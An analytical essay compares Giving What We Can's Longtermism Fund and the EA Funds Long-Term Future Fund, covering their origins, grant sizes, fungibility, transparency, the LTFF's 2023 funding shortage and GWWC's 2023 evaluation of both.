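# Giving What We Can's Longtermism Fund and the EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund compared

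## Why a second longtermist fund was created, 2017 to 2022

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Longtermism Fund were charitable funds for donors who wanted to reduce the risk of a worldwide catastrophe from advanced AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. Each pooled money from many donors, and a small group of grantmakers decided which people and organisations received it. The LTFF began in 2017 and the Longtermism Fund in August 2022. Both closed in 2026.

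Both funds are based on longtermism, which Giving What We Can (GWWC) described in its August 2022 newsletter as the view that shaping the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism gained support within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or effort does the most good. EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund alongside funds for animal welfare, global health and the movement's own infrastructure. GWWC asks people to pledge part of their income, typically a tenth, to charity, and recommends charities and funds on its donation platform. It started the Longtermism Fund and asked Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, to choose the grants.

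In November 2023 Longview took full ownership of the newer fund, the Longtermism Fund, which became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Michael Townsend, then a researcher at GWWC, wrote in *Evaluation report* (2023) that the grantmaking did not materially change and that Longview would publish the grant reports GWWC had been writing.

### What the LTFF was for

The LTFF's first manager warned donors early on to expect grants to new organisations, and said that donors who preferred established ones had a reason to give elsewhere. By late 2020 a committee of five volunteers ran the fund, and all but one of its November 2020 grants went to individuals. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, wrote that the fund granted about $1.35 million a year in 2019 and 2020, over three rounds a year.

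Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's five managers, explained why larger funders had left room for its small grants in a December 2020 question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Open Philanthropy, the largest longtermist funder, very rarely made a grant below about $300,000. Many private donors disliked giving to individuals and young groups, which often lacked charity status, so the gifts were not tax-deductible. The fund was legally set up to make such grants, and its managers could quickly find references for unknown applicants through people they knew. Habryka doubted that the fund had the staff to evaluate large organisations year after year, and supporting three of them at $500,000 each would have taken almost the whole budget. In *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* (2020), the fund had also claimed a comparative advantage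 in small grants. Linch (2023), writing for EA Funds, still gave $300,000 as the upper limit of the grants the fund specialised in.

The LTFF's portfolio was partly a response to other grantmakers. Habryka thought that if Open Philanthropy and another large grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had not existed, much more of the LTFF's money would have gone to established organisations.

Donors did not always understand what the LTFF funded. In a survey, some were disappointed that it did nothing on climate change, and others were surprised by how many of its grants concerned AI. One participant in the 2020 thread estimated from the grant list that AI had received about 19 times as much as pandemics, although the two appeared side by side on the fund's page. A round of grants in April 2019 had also drawn heavy criticism on the forum. In the 2020 thread, Jonas Vollmer, who by then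 headed EA Funds and advised the LTFF but was not one of its managers, said he thought some of those grants "weren't good".

### The proposal of December 2020

Vollmer proposed a second fund when asked about the LTFF's next three to ten years. He wrote that many of the LTFF's grants were speculative and hard for people less involved in effective altruism to understand, so donating required a lot of trust in the managers. He still considered those grants plausibly the best use of longtermist money. But he saw "significant donor demand" for an option that required less trust, which he thought might be a reason to create a second, more "mainstream" fund that gave to most longtermist institutes. He added that its funding would overlap heavily with Open Philanthropy's.

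The LTFF's managers had their own reasons to consider a second fund. Adam Gleave, another of the five, thought a fund that could explain its grants would be easier to hold to account, raise more money, and attract people who did not know the managers. He suggested splitting the LTFF into one fund that relied on trust and a more legible one, where a donor without specialist background could follow the case for each grant. Habryka believed that pressure towards safer grants had already lowered the LTFF's expected value "by a lot". A separate fund for cautious donors could relieve some of that pressure. A further comment described the split as "tentatively on the roadmap".

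One participant who liked the idea warned that it would be easy to carry out in a "disingenuous and manipulative" way. A crude version, simple to run, would give a tenth of the money to each of the ten leading longtermist organisations. If Open Philanthropy then reduced its own grants by the same amounts, the organisations would be no better off, while donors believed they had helped them. The reply was that the fund could openly tell donors that its money would displace part of Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget. This addresses the honesty of the arrangement, but a well-informed donor would still face the harder question of what the donation achieves.

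EA Funds never built the second fund. Townsend later recalled that its team, with input from LTFF managers, had considered a "Legible Longtermism Fund" and favoured the idea, but he understood that the team lacked the capacity to set it up. This is consistent with Vollmer's 2020 statement that grantmaking capacity was the main limit on the LTFF's own growth.

### The launch in August 2022

GWWC and Longview announced the Longtermism Fund on 11 August 2022, five days before the American release of *What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism, and the timing was deliberate. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris (2022) expected the book to help make longtermism far more mainstream and wanted to give its readers something to do. They thought donating would be the easiest option for most people. Their model was GiveWell, the charity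 evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year from more than 100,000 donors.

The fund would look for organisations that met one or both of two tests:

- The case for the organisation's cost-effectiveness is compelling and open, and most donors interested in longtermism can understand it.
- The organisation may gain from having many donors instead of one large one. A group that promotes longtermist ideas to the public, for instance, might be more effective with broad backing.

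The two criteria were joined by "and/or", so read literally, an organisation could still qualify under the second even if its case was hard to explain. But the examples of likely recipients were all easy to explain: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks (which works on nuclear weapons policy), and two AI research centres, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

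GWWC handled the fund's communications, and Longview did the research and chose the grants. Organisations could not apply for funding. When a reader asked about this, Townsend said the fund would review the policy within its first year. Another reader, the forecaster Nuño Sempere, pointed out that none of the listed managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity. Townsend replied that in those fields the fund would rely heavily on outside expertise, including the work of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, a newer grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

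Townsend and colleagues recommended a fund based on how much donors already knew. They called the LTFF "an excellent donation opportunity" for people with a lot of context on effective altruism and longtermism, and it was already the most popular longtermist option among GWWC's members. The Longtermism Fund was for newcomers, who would probably prefer larger organisations whose work took less explaining. The launch announcement contained no claim that one fund would do more good per dollar than the other.

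### Fungibility

Both funds were small compared with the institutions around them. Open Philanthropy spent mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed mostly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2020 a participant in the LTFF's thread complained that there seemed to be only one large funder. By the summer of 2022 the FTX Future Fund was another. The small funds were not wholly separate from the large ones. EA Funds disclosed in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of the LTFF's budget over the previous year, and that the LTFF's chair had worked for both organisations at once.

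Because so much money was available, small donors had reason to ask whether their gifts added anything. Fungibility is the degree to which one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same recipient. In a hypothetical case, a biosecurity institute needs $1,000,000 for the coming year, and a foundation is ready to pay all of it. A pooled fund then gives the institute $100,000, and the foundation lowers its own grant to $900,000. The institute still has $1,000,000, and the foundation spends the $100,000 it saved on the best project it had previously turned down. In effect, the small donors have paid for that project, which they may never have heard of. If the foundation had cut its grant by only $60,000, the gift would have been 60 per cent fungible, giving the institute $40,000 of new money and leaving the foundation $60,000 for its next project.

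More generally, if a share *f* of a gift displaces other money, each dollar is worth (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*, where *a* is the good an extra dollar does at the named recipient and *b* is the good it does at the other funder's next project. If *b* is about as large as *a*, fungibility makes little difference. It matters when the donor thinks the other funder's next project would do much less good.

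Townsend and colleagues conceded that major funders would often respond to the new fund's grants by giving less. They offered five reasons not to worry about this, some much stronger than others.

Their best argument is that the displacement is good because it frees money for other funders who are trying to do the same thing. They added the necessary condition that donors whose values differ from those of Open Philanthropy and Longview "may not want to donate to the fund". The 2020 thread had asked for this to be stated openly, and the statement is correct as far as it goes. But accepting displacement sits awkwardly with the fund's selling point, which was that newcomers could understand its grants. To the extent that the money was fungible, a newcomer who chose the Longtermism Fund for that reason would be paying for whatever Open Philanthropy funded next, and nothing guaranteed that this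 would be easy to understand.

A related argument was that good projects were going without money, and that more money in total would let funders lower their bar. They would indeed be able to, but the evidence that good projects were going unfunded was weak. The Future Fund had accepted only 4 per cent of the applications in its 2022 round, which shows that many people applied, but a donor needs to know how good the best rejected projects were. The argument also requires the fund to bring in new money, because a donor who switched from the LTFF would add nothing to the total.

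Coordination was another reason for the fund. The three expected that many organisations would prefer being funded by individual donors rather than a single foundation, and if small donors supported those organisations, the foundations could concentrate on niche work. Such a gift can do some good even when the recipient's budget stays the same, because the recipient depends less on one donor. Linch, commenting on the launch, found this the most exciting thing about the fund. Townsend reported that Caleb, of EA Funds, and a reviewer at Open Philanthropy also expected some organisations to prefer the new fund's money. However, all of them were funders or close to funders, and the announcement cited no recipient who had expressed this preference.

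The two remaining replies are weaker. One was that the fund might eventually grow large enough to find its own opportunities, but this could not help anyone deciding in August 2022. The other was that funds let individuals coordinate through expert grantmakers. That is true of pooled funds in general, including the LTFF, so it gives no reason to think this fund's grants would be less fungible.

### Would the best grants be legible?

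Sempere objected in the comments that a legibility requirement might screen out some opportunities, though it might also help longtermism reach more donors. He asked whether GWWC expected the best opportunities to fall above or below the bar. His own intuition was that they might fall below it.

Linch thought the drawback was smaller than it looked, since a skilled grantmaker who found a great but illegible project could refer it to another funder. Caleb agreed with GWWC and welcomed an option "less weird than LTFF". He added that excellent illegible projects already had good sources of funding in the LTFF and the Future Fund's regranting programme, though he said he was probably biased. These replies address whether such projects would get funded, but Sempere's question also concerns the fund's donors, who get no credit for a brilliant grant that the fund refers elsewhere.

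Townsend replied that he might share Sempere's intuition about benefit per dollar. Some of the LTFF's smaller grants might be more cost-effective than the typical grant he expected from the new fund, though this was hard to judge before it had made any. He thought legibility might even help in some cases, if an organisation valued money from a fund with broad and visible support. As for total benefit, he saw no shortage of suitable work. He had just checked the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and a significant amount of what they supported looked legible enough for the Longtermism Fund.

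By November 2023, Townsend no longer thought the LTFF's small grants might be more cost-effective. In a footnote to his evaluation of the Longtermism Fund for GWWC, which had itself launched the fund, he wrote that he now understood both funds better, but he gave no further reasons. The evaluation could not establish which fund did more with an extra dollar, so his change of view is not a finding in favour of the Longtermism Fund. He also accepted part of Sempere's point, acknowledging that the fund might pass over illegible projects of high impact and was not an ideal fit for donors who expected such projects to be more cost-effective.

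### November 2022

Three months after the launch, FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund stopped making grants. The launch announcement had argued that small donations mattered "even with the large amount of funding currently available", a qualification that was now out of date. With fewer large funders, a project was less likely to have another potential backer, and the next project in line for a remaining funder's money was likely to be better than before. A small donor's dollar therefore probably went further, and the fungibility objection became somewhat weaker.

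Other parts of the case for the fund got weaker. Caleb had named two funders for projects that were excellent but hard to explain, and one of them no longer existed, which left more of that work to the LTFF. By 2023 EA Funds was asking donors for about $2.7 million to fund the LTFF for six months. The Longtermism Fund had lost one of the outside grantmakers whose judgement on AI and biosecurity it had planned to draw on. The expectation that longtermism's public following would grow also held up poorly. Townsend later wrote that he had perceived a move away from longtermism and was disappointed, because he found the idea compelling. The fund still went ahead, and in December 2022 it reported its first grants, including $30,000 for research at the think tank Rethink Priorities (Longtermism Fund, 2022).

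## What the two funds paid for and what they disclosed, 2022 to 2026

The Longtermism Fund made its first round of grants in December 2022. Besides the $30,000 for Rethink Priorities, the round included $70,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), $60,000 for the biosecurity group SecureBio and $15,000 for the Council on Strategic Risks. The LTFF was making about five grants a week at the time.

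| Fund and period | Grants or recipients | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism Fund, December 2022 | 4 | $175,000 | $44,000 | $45,000 |
| Longtermism Fund / Emerging Challenges Fund, 2023 | 8 | $732,000 | $92,000 | $90,000 |
| Emerging Challenges Fund, 2024 | 10 | $1.29 million | $129,000 | – |
| Emerging Challenges Fund, 2025 | 6 | – | – | – |
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 | $18,000 |
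| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 | – |
| LTFF, 2017 to 2026 | over 820 | just under $35 million | about $42,000 | – |

The first round's figures come from Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), and Longview listed the grants for 2023 and 2024 when it released its 2024 report. For the LTFF, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the sixteen months to that date, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the next eleven. EA Funds gave the LTFF's lifetime total when it announced the fund's closure.

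### Grant sizes

The two funds' mean grants were close at first, at about $44,000 and $37,000. The medians were much further apart, because a few large grants raised the Long-Term Future Fund's mean. Half of the 261 grants in its published table were for $18,000 or less. A reader of its August 2023 post on funding priorities put the 5th and 95th percentiles of its grants at $2,000 and $169,000.

Later the funds' mean grant sizes diverged too. The Longtermism Fund had based its first grants on the little more than $175,000 it had received from 295 donors. As donations grew, Longview made larger grants but only a few more of them. The Council on Strategic Risks, for example, received $15,000 in 2022 and $210,000 in 2024. When the LTFF ran short of money, it went from making about 20 grants a month to 13, and its mean grant size hardly changed.

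*Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) reports that the fund made six grants in 2025 and raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors. If the grants used all of that money, they averaged $250,000. The fund's grants through 2024 total $2.2 million, so its lifetime total was probably over $3.5 million, about a tenth of the LTFF's.

Joint funding probably does not distort these figures. Longview marked six of the 2023 and 2024 grants as going to projects that its other funds or partners also supported. Three of those amounts match the ones in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), which covers only this fund's grants, so they seem to be the fund's own share. The projects received more in total. Longview reported only a combined $733,000 for six of the ten 2024 recipients, so a median for that year is impossible to calculate.

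### Organisations and individuals

Longview's fund mostly gave organisations grants for specific costs. CHAI's $70,000 was for graduate students, affiliated researchers and research infrastructure. The fund's largest grant of 2023, $220,000, went mainly towards staff at ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center that tested whether AI systems were capable of catastrophic harm. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, and later became the independent organisation METR. It needed millions of dollars over the following 18 months, so the fund was one of several contributors.

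Some smaller grants filled gaps that other funders left. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics received $80,000 to employ a director of research and administration, because its government and foundation grants could generally be spent only on research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative received $100,000 for a workshop on discouraging states from building biological weapons. Longview judged that this was probably the organisation's most promising biosecurity work without other funding. The fungibility objection applies less to grants like these than to a grant to ARC Evals, which any large funder could have made.

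The six recipients that shared $733,000 in 2024 were civil society organisations invited to help draft the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. Longview argued that they needed money quickly and had to stay credibly independent of any single interest group. Of the fund's grants, these most clearly met its second selection test, the benefit of having many donors. The independence was limited, however, because Longview alone decided where the donors' money went.

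The LTFF typically funded individuals. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, received $180,000 for a year's work, and one participant in a summer course on machine learning safety received $745. Fund managers often aimed to pay new grantees about 70 per cent of what they would earn in industry. The fund also paid $15,000 for a science fiction or fantasy novel based on the effective altruism community and $4,000 for research on creatine and cognition.

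The LTFF gave larger sums to new projects. Leap Laboratories received $195,000 in seed funding to study how AI models work internally. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, received $316,000 in June 2022. Many of its participants later applied to the LTFF to continue their research, so funding the programme also brought the fund more applicants.

The two funds' grantmaking areas overlapped. At its launch, the Longtermism Fund named the Centre for the Governance of AI as one of its likely recipients. Four months earlier, the LTFF had awarded the Centre $401,537. This was the largest grant in the LTFF's table for the period and more than twice the total of the Longtermism Fund's first round. The LTFF also paid $72,000 for a retreat that the Alignment Research Center held for winners of a research contest.

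### How money reached them

Anyone could apply to the LTFF at any time, for almost any kind of project within its purpose. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. When one manager was very keen and the rest were neutral, the fund leaned towards approval, reasoning that it would find more exceptional projects by backing individual enthusiasm than by seeking consensus. It awarded $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering AI safety, after a vote, although two of the managers who had examined the grant closely doubted that it met the bar.

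Longview's fund took no applications and chose from organisations that Longview was already investigating for its major donors. Townsend described one grant that another funder had referred to Longview, which then consulted two outside advisers. An unknown researcher with a good idea could therefore apply to the LTFF but had almost no way to get a grant from Longview's fund.

### The share for AI

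About three in four of the LTFF's listed grants between January 2022 and April 2023 concerned AI. At Longview's fund, one in four grants concerned AI in the first round, three in eight in 2023 and at least six in ten in 2024. AI's share of that fund's grant money in the same three periods was 40 per cent, 59 per cent and at least 57 per cent.

The Longtermism Fund deliberately spread its first round of grants across several causes. Giving What We Can explained that even expert grantmakers were unsure which risk an extra dollar would reduce most, and that the fund would keep supporting several causes unless one proved persistently more cost-effective. LTFF managers cared less about funding a range of causes. Some thought that if the LTFF had only $100,000 to spend over six months, none of it should go to biosecurity.

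By 2025 this difference had largely disappeared. Every theme Longview Philanthropy named for that year's six grants involved AI, including the work on biological misuse and the US-China dialogue on arms control. A donor who had chosen the newer fund in 2022 for its mix of causes was now supporting a portfolio much closer in subject to the LTFF's, though its grants still went to organisations.

### The LTFF's shortage of money in 2023

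The LTFF accepted 37.4 per cent of applications in the period to April 2023 and 19.3 per cent in the next eleven months. Both rates count applications that the managers rejected without a full evaluation. Applications also fell, from 90 a month in early 2023 to 75 a month in the later period (825 in total), so a rise in applications does not explain the lower rate. The year 2022 may have been the exception, since the fund accepted only 34 of 211 applications in 2020, about 16 per cent, according to the figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*.

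The main cause was a shortage of money. After FTX collapsed, the LTFF raised its threshold for funding from 2.0 to 2.5. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28 per cent of the fund's earlier 2022 grants would have fallen below the new threshold. In July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that had met the threshold. By August it had raised the threshold to 2.9.

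Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, set out the appeal for $2.7 million in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp 2023). They attributed the low donations partly to FTX and probably also to weak technology shares and cryptocurrency. Habryka told readers that he had reservations about the LTFF and had not been raising money for it publicly, but he thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. His reluctance makes the endorsement more credible than an ordinary appeal, although he was judging his own fund's prospective grants.

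At the same time, the LTFF was separating from Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40 to 45 per cent of the fund's money in 2022. EA Funds said that since the Future Fund's closure both organisations had wanted a visibly independent grantmaker, partly so that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal, who worked for Open Philanthropy, would step down as the LTFF's chair. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match of two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

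Before the match, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the LTFF a dollar less. With the match, each dollar brought in two more from Open Philanthropy. But Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to its other longtermist grants. In the notation of the fungibility formula, with the LTFF as the recipient, a matched dollar was worth 3*a* − 2*b*. This is 3*a* for a donor who thinks the other grants are worthless, and *a*, the same as without the match, for a donor who thinks they are as good as the LTFF.

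Donors filled the match by late December 2023, and by the spring of 2024 the threshold was back to about its early-2023 level. The separation was incomplete, because two further grants, for 2025, provided $602,000 towards EA Funds' running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds operating expenses*.

### What donors could read

In the Longtermism Fund's first two reports, GWWC described the recipient of each grant, usually in a paragraph or more, and added a short statement from Longview on why it had recommended the grant and what the money would pay for. GWWC planned a report about every six months. The second came out two months late, in August 2023, and GWWC apologised, partly blaming delays in paying the grants. Longview later moved to annual reports.

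None of those early write-ups gave the case against a grant. Townsend found that Longview had considered possible downsides in almost all the internal reasoning he could see, but that the public reports had left them out. He attributed the omission largely to GWWC, his own employer. He thought the LTFF gave less information overall but presented it more even-handedly.

The LTFF's longer write-ups support what he said. In explaining a $72,827 grant for an AI safety workshop in Japan, Parikh said he had cut his estimate of its cost-effectiveness by a factor of four because he had doubts about the organiser, the company Conjecture, and about whether it needed the money. Habryka recommended $220,000 for the researcher Alexander Turner although he disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of Turner's research, because the work had been good enough to show him that he was at least partly wrong.

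But the LTFF wrote up only 15 grants at this length in its report covering the period to April 2023 and six in the next, about one in twenty each time. Most of the others had a line in a table or in the fund's public database. The first report also came late, as it covered grants from January 2022 onward but cannot have appeared before July 2023.

The fund's table of grants to April 2023 lists 69 of 261 as anonymous, including one of $250,000 for a large conference. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund to leave them out of public reports. Over the next eleven months, the fund withheld the names of 25 grantees, who received $790,251, and omitted another 13, who received $529,819. Those 38 grants made up a quarter of the money granted in that period.

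Privacy is useful where research could help someone build a weapon. Zhang described a $17,000 grant to an anonymous researcher for work on the security of new biotechnology, and thought it might be the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year. Even so, he had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants, because he suspected that some people asked for anonymity only to avoid the nuisance of a public link to a funder. At least one other manager disagreed with him.

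Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, criticised both funds in response to GWWC's evaluation. He thought donors should be able to read the original case for each grant. The LTFF published such cases for only a tiny minority of its grants, and there were almost no follow-up evaluations. Longview wrote a few paragraphs on each grant, but Grilo argued that it could share more with little extra work if its internal process was as solid as GWWC had found. His criticism applies more strongly to Longview, which made a handful of grants a year and had already written down its arguments, although some of that material was confidential. Full write-ups of 141 grants would have taken the LTFF's managers a good deal of time.

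The LTFF did more than Longview to show donors what their next dollar would buy. Zhang and Parikh warned that people often assume a donation pays for a charity's average work, or its best. For the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them. The two then drew applications at random from each group, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples:

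- With $100,000 for six months, the fund might pay a computer science graduate $55,000 to look for new ways in which AI models fail.
- With $5 million, it might also pay $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish.
- With $10 million, it might pay $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think especially important.

A second post followed in November 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund published a third in 2024, describing nine fictionalised cases, costing from $6,000 to $175,000, that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. It did not say which it had accepted, and one reader complained that this was what they most wanted to know. The closest Longview came to this was in November 2025, when it said that extra money would go to organisations it investigated in 2026 and referred readers to its past grants.

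### What came of the grants

The widest outside check on the LTFF covered grants made before the Longtermism Fund existed. In 2021 a researcher reviewed 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, worth $803,650 in total, mostly by searching online for what the grantees had produced. The researcher judged that six had done better than expected, five had done about as well as expected, three had fallen short of the researcher's hopes, and three had failed. There was too little information to judge the other six, which received 36 per cent of the money.

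Those results are respectable for speculative grants, but they measure each project against its own aims, not how much good the fund did per dollar. A single outstanding project could outweigh all the rest. By 2022, the LTFF also had mostly different managers and far more money. Linch and calebp wrote in August 2023 that EA Funds was working with outside investigators to evaluate more of its past grants and compare them with Open Philanthropy's.

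Donors' information about more recent grants came mainly from the managers' own accounts of a few cases, which Zhang cautioned were probably unrepresentative. A $1,500 grant for computing time led to a published paper and benchmark on whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones, which they do not naturally do. Logan Smith, whom the fund had supported for two years at $40,000 every six months, published work with colleagues on finding interpretable features inside language models. Zhang counted this line of research among the most meaningful safety advances of 2023, but a senior figure in the field who read his draft strongly objected, arguing that similar work by Anthropic was much more valuable.

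Zhang also revised his view of one of his own grants. In 2022 he had felt "really good" about giving $200,000 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform. By June 2023 he was less sure, because funding had become much scarcer after FTX's collapse, but he was still broadly glad that the platform existed.

Longview gave an update on all eight of its 2023 grants in the Emerging Challenges Fund's 2024 report, so it could not pick only the successes. It reported in one-line summaries that FAR.AI had found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI systems, METR had automated some of its evaluations, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". None of the eight summaries mentions a disappointment, and some describe an activity more than a result. Other funders had also supported several of the projects, so a grant of $20,000 or $220,000 from the fund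 can be credited with only part of what those projects achieved.

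## The 2023 evaluation and the advice that followed

Donors who wanted an independent view of either fund had little to go on until November 2023, when Giving What We Can (GWWC) published evaluations of both. The evaluations were part of a project called "evaluating the evaluators", where "evaluator" meant any charity evaluator or grantmaker whose judgement GWWC might rely on. The United States alone has more than a million charities, far too many for GWWC's researchers to assess, so they had to decide whose recommendations to share with donors. GWWC acknowledges that until 2023 they chose evaluators based on reputation and on whether an evaluator's stated approach seemed to suit GWWC's donors.

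### How GWWC evaluated the evaluators

GWWC looked at six evaluators, two each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk, and finished five of the evaluations. It spent about 10 researcher-days on each, or one week's work for two people, and planning and correspondence took up much of that. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes four steps:

1. The researchers drew up general questions and asked the evaluator for information.
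2. From the answers they identified the cruxes, meaning the questions that would decide whether and how to rely on the evaluator.
3. They sent the cruxes to the evaluator for comment and sometimes changed them.
4. They investigated the cruxes, sharing their thinking along the way, until they felt able to justify a decision.

The deciding questions for Longview's fund were how good its grantmaking process was, how cost-effective its past grants had been, and how it compared with the LTFF.

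The standard for a recommendation changed during the project. GWWC had planned to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that nobody could claim that. Townsend explained that an evaluator passed if GWWC had not evaluated any alternative that looked clearly better in advance, so an evaluator could pass because it had few rivals. In Giving What We Can's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, the research team accepted that it might recommend the only evaluator in a field without being particularly impressed by its work.

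Catastrophic risk was close to being such a field. Most of the other funders that GWWC knew of did not take money from ordinary donors. The main exception was the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. GWWC chose to evaluate the LTFF ahead of it because GWWC's donors had been giving most to the LTFF. It chose Longview because six of the 16 fundraising organisations it surveyed said they would consider relying on Longview after a favourable review. GWWC hoped to evaluate the Founders Pledge fund in 2024, but GWWC's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) still lists it as unevaluated. GWWC had therefore not evaluated the main alternative when it wrote in 2023 that it knew of no clearly better option than the LTFF and the Longtermism Fund.

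### What GWWC found at Longview

Townsend examined Longview's grantmaking as a whole. Many of the fund's grants were likely to replace money from Longview's major donors, who would then spend it on other projects Longview recommended, so donations to the fund partly supported the rest of Longview's work.

Longview showed GWWC nearly all of its internal reasoning for several of the fund's grants. For the others, GWWC saw what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer considerations. Longview also shared its process documents, the questionnaires it sent to grantees, an annotated list of its advisers, and some or all of its reasoning on six other grants or investigations.

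Townsend described two grants without naming them. One was the fund's grant that another funder had referred to Longview. Longview consulted two outside advisers, questioned the referring funder, obtained references on the people involved and made further money conditional on the first year's performance. Townsend looked for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found nothing significant. But he had no direct experience in the project's technical field, so although he could judge the logic, he had to trust Longview and its advisers for most of the premises.

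The other grant, which was several years old and did not come from the fund, is better evidence because GWWC knew the grantee and could see what had happened since. Longview had considered the case against the grant and forecast how the grantee would do on key measures. It had also sized its contribution to avoid a standoff in which several funders each wait for another to pay. Longview did not check the forecasts thoroughly in its follow-up documents, so GWWC checked them against public information and found that the grantee had matched or beaten them. The weakness was that Longview's assessment of the people involved contained nothing negative.

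GWWC formed a very positive impression of Longview. Longview had a wider network than the researchers expected and used it both to find projects and to help start them. It ranked its options against one another and funded the best, and it usually wrote down why the case for a grant was stronger than the case against it. GWWC found it harder to judge how well Longview rejected weak proposals, because the researchers saw only one grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined to fund.

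The criticisms were mostly about consistency. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. It had barely discussed the size of at least one grant. It also had no common measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed bar for funding, whereas the LTFF had both. Longview replied that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that maintaining a scoring system would take time away from finding and assessing grants, which persuaded Townsend. The reply is reasonable for a fund making so few grants, but without a scoring system GWWC had no scores to compare with the LTFF's.

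### What GWWC found at the LTFF

According to its results page, Giving What We Can thought the LTFF attracted high-quality applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them. It also counted the LTFF's large unmet need for money in the fund's favour, because a fund that is turning away good applications can use more donations well. This fits what the LTFF reported that summer, when it was holding back grants that met its own threshold.

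The LTFF needed to improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality" of its recorded reasoning, and to answer applicants faster. GWWC attributed both problems mainly to the difficulty of expanding the fund's grantmaking capacity as applications grew. By early 2023, applications were arriving at about five times the 2020 rate.

Sparse records also make a grantmaker harder to evaluate. If a grant's file contains no objections, a reader can't tell whether the manager considered some and dismissed them or never thought of any. Some of the difference GWWC saw between the two funds could therefore have come from what their staff wrote down.

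### The verdict

GWWC found "no clear, justifiable reasons" to think a donor's extra dollar would be better spent at one fund than the other, and it recommended both as top-rated funds.

Townsend thought Longview's process had less room for improvement, but he warned against concluding that its grants were more cost-effective. He was right, because a good process helps a grantmaker choose well among the projects it considers, but the value of a donation also depends on how good those projects are and whether others would have funded them.

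Under the fungibility formula, a fund with a more careful process can still do less good per dollar. Suppose a careful fund picks projects worth 10 units of good per dollar, but 80 per cent of its money displaces money from other funders, who then spend it on projects worth 6. A dollar given to the careful fund achieves 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 units, slightly less than a dollar given to a less careful fund whose projects are worth 7 but which displaces nobody. These numbers are invented, and a small change in any of them would reverse the order. GWWC had no estimates to use instead. It believed that Longview's fund was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to displace other money. It was confident that Longview coordinated well with other funders, but the evidence was mostly indirect, and Townsend cautioned that he had not checked detailed examples.

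In the same round, GWWC did choose between two animal welfare funds, recommending EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund over Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme, which had done slightly less well on several proxies for the value of an extra dollar. Catastrophic risk grants are harder to evaluate because experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and there are no widely accepted measures of success. Townsend and his colleague Sjir Hoeijmakers had some experience of grantmaking in the field but no deep knowledge of its subjects. They asked for outside comments only after writing a draft. Two of the three reviewers they thanked worked at Founders Pledge, which ran a competing fund and so had little reason to be lenient with Longview.

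With so little time and expertise, GWWC would probably have missed a small or moderate difference between the funds. Its verdict is decent evidence that neither fund was a poor choice, but weak evidence that they were equally good.

### Whether an equal split follows

GWWC also decided that its new Risks and Resilience Fund would give half its money to each fund. The even split does not follow from the verdict alone, because if two funds have the same expected value per dollar, any split between them has the same expected value, including giving everything to one.

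Diminishing returns could justify a split, because each fund would pay for its best remaining projects first. But Townsend expected both funds to have ample capacity to make more grants, and thought GWWC's money would not strongly affect the quality of either fund's grants in the short term. On that assumption, a split does no harm but has no advantage. Spreading risk is another possible reason to split, though it matters little to a donor who only wants to maximise expected impact.

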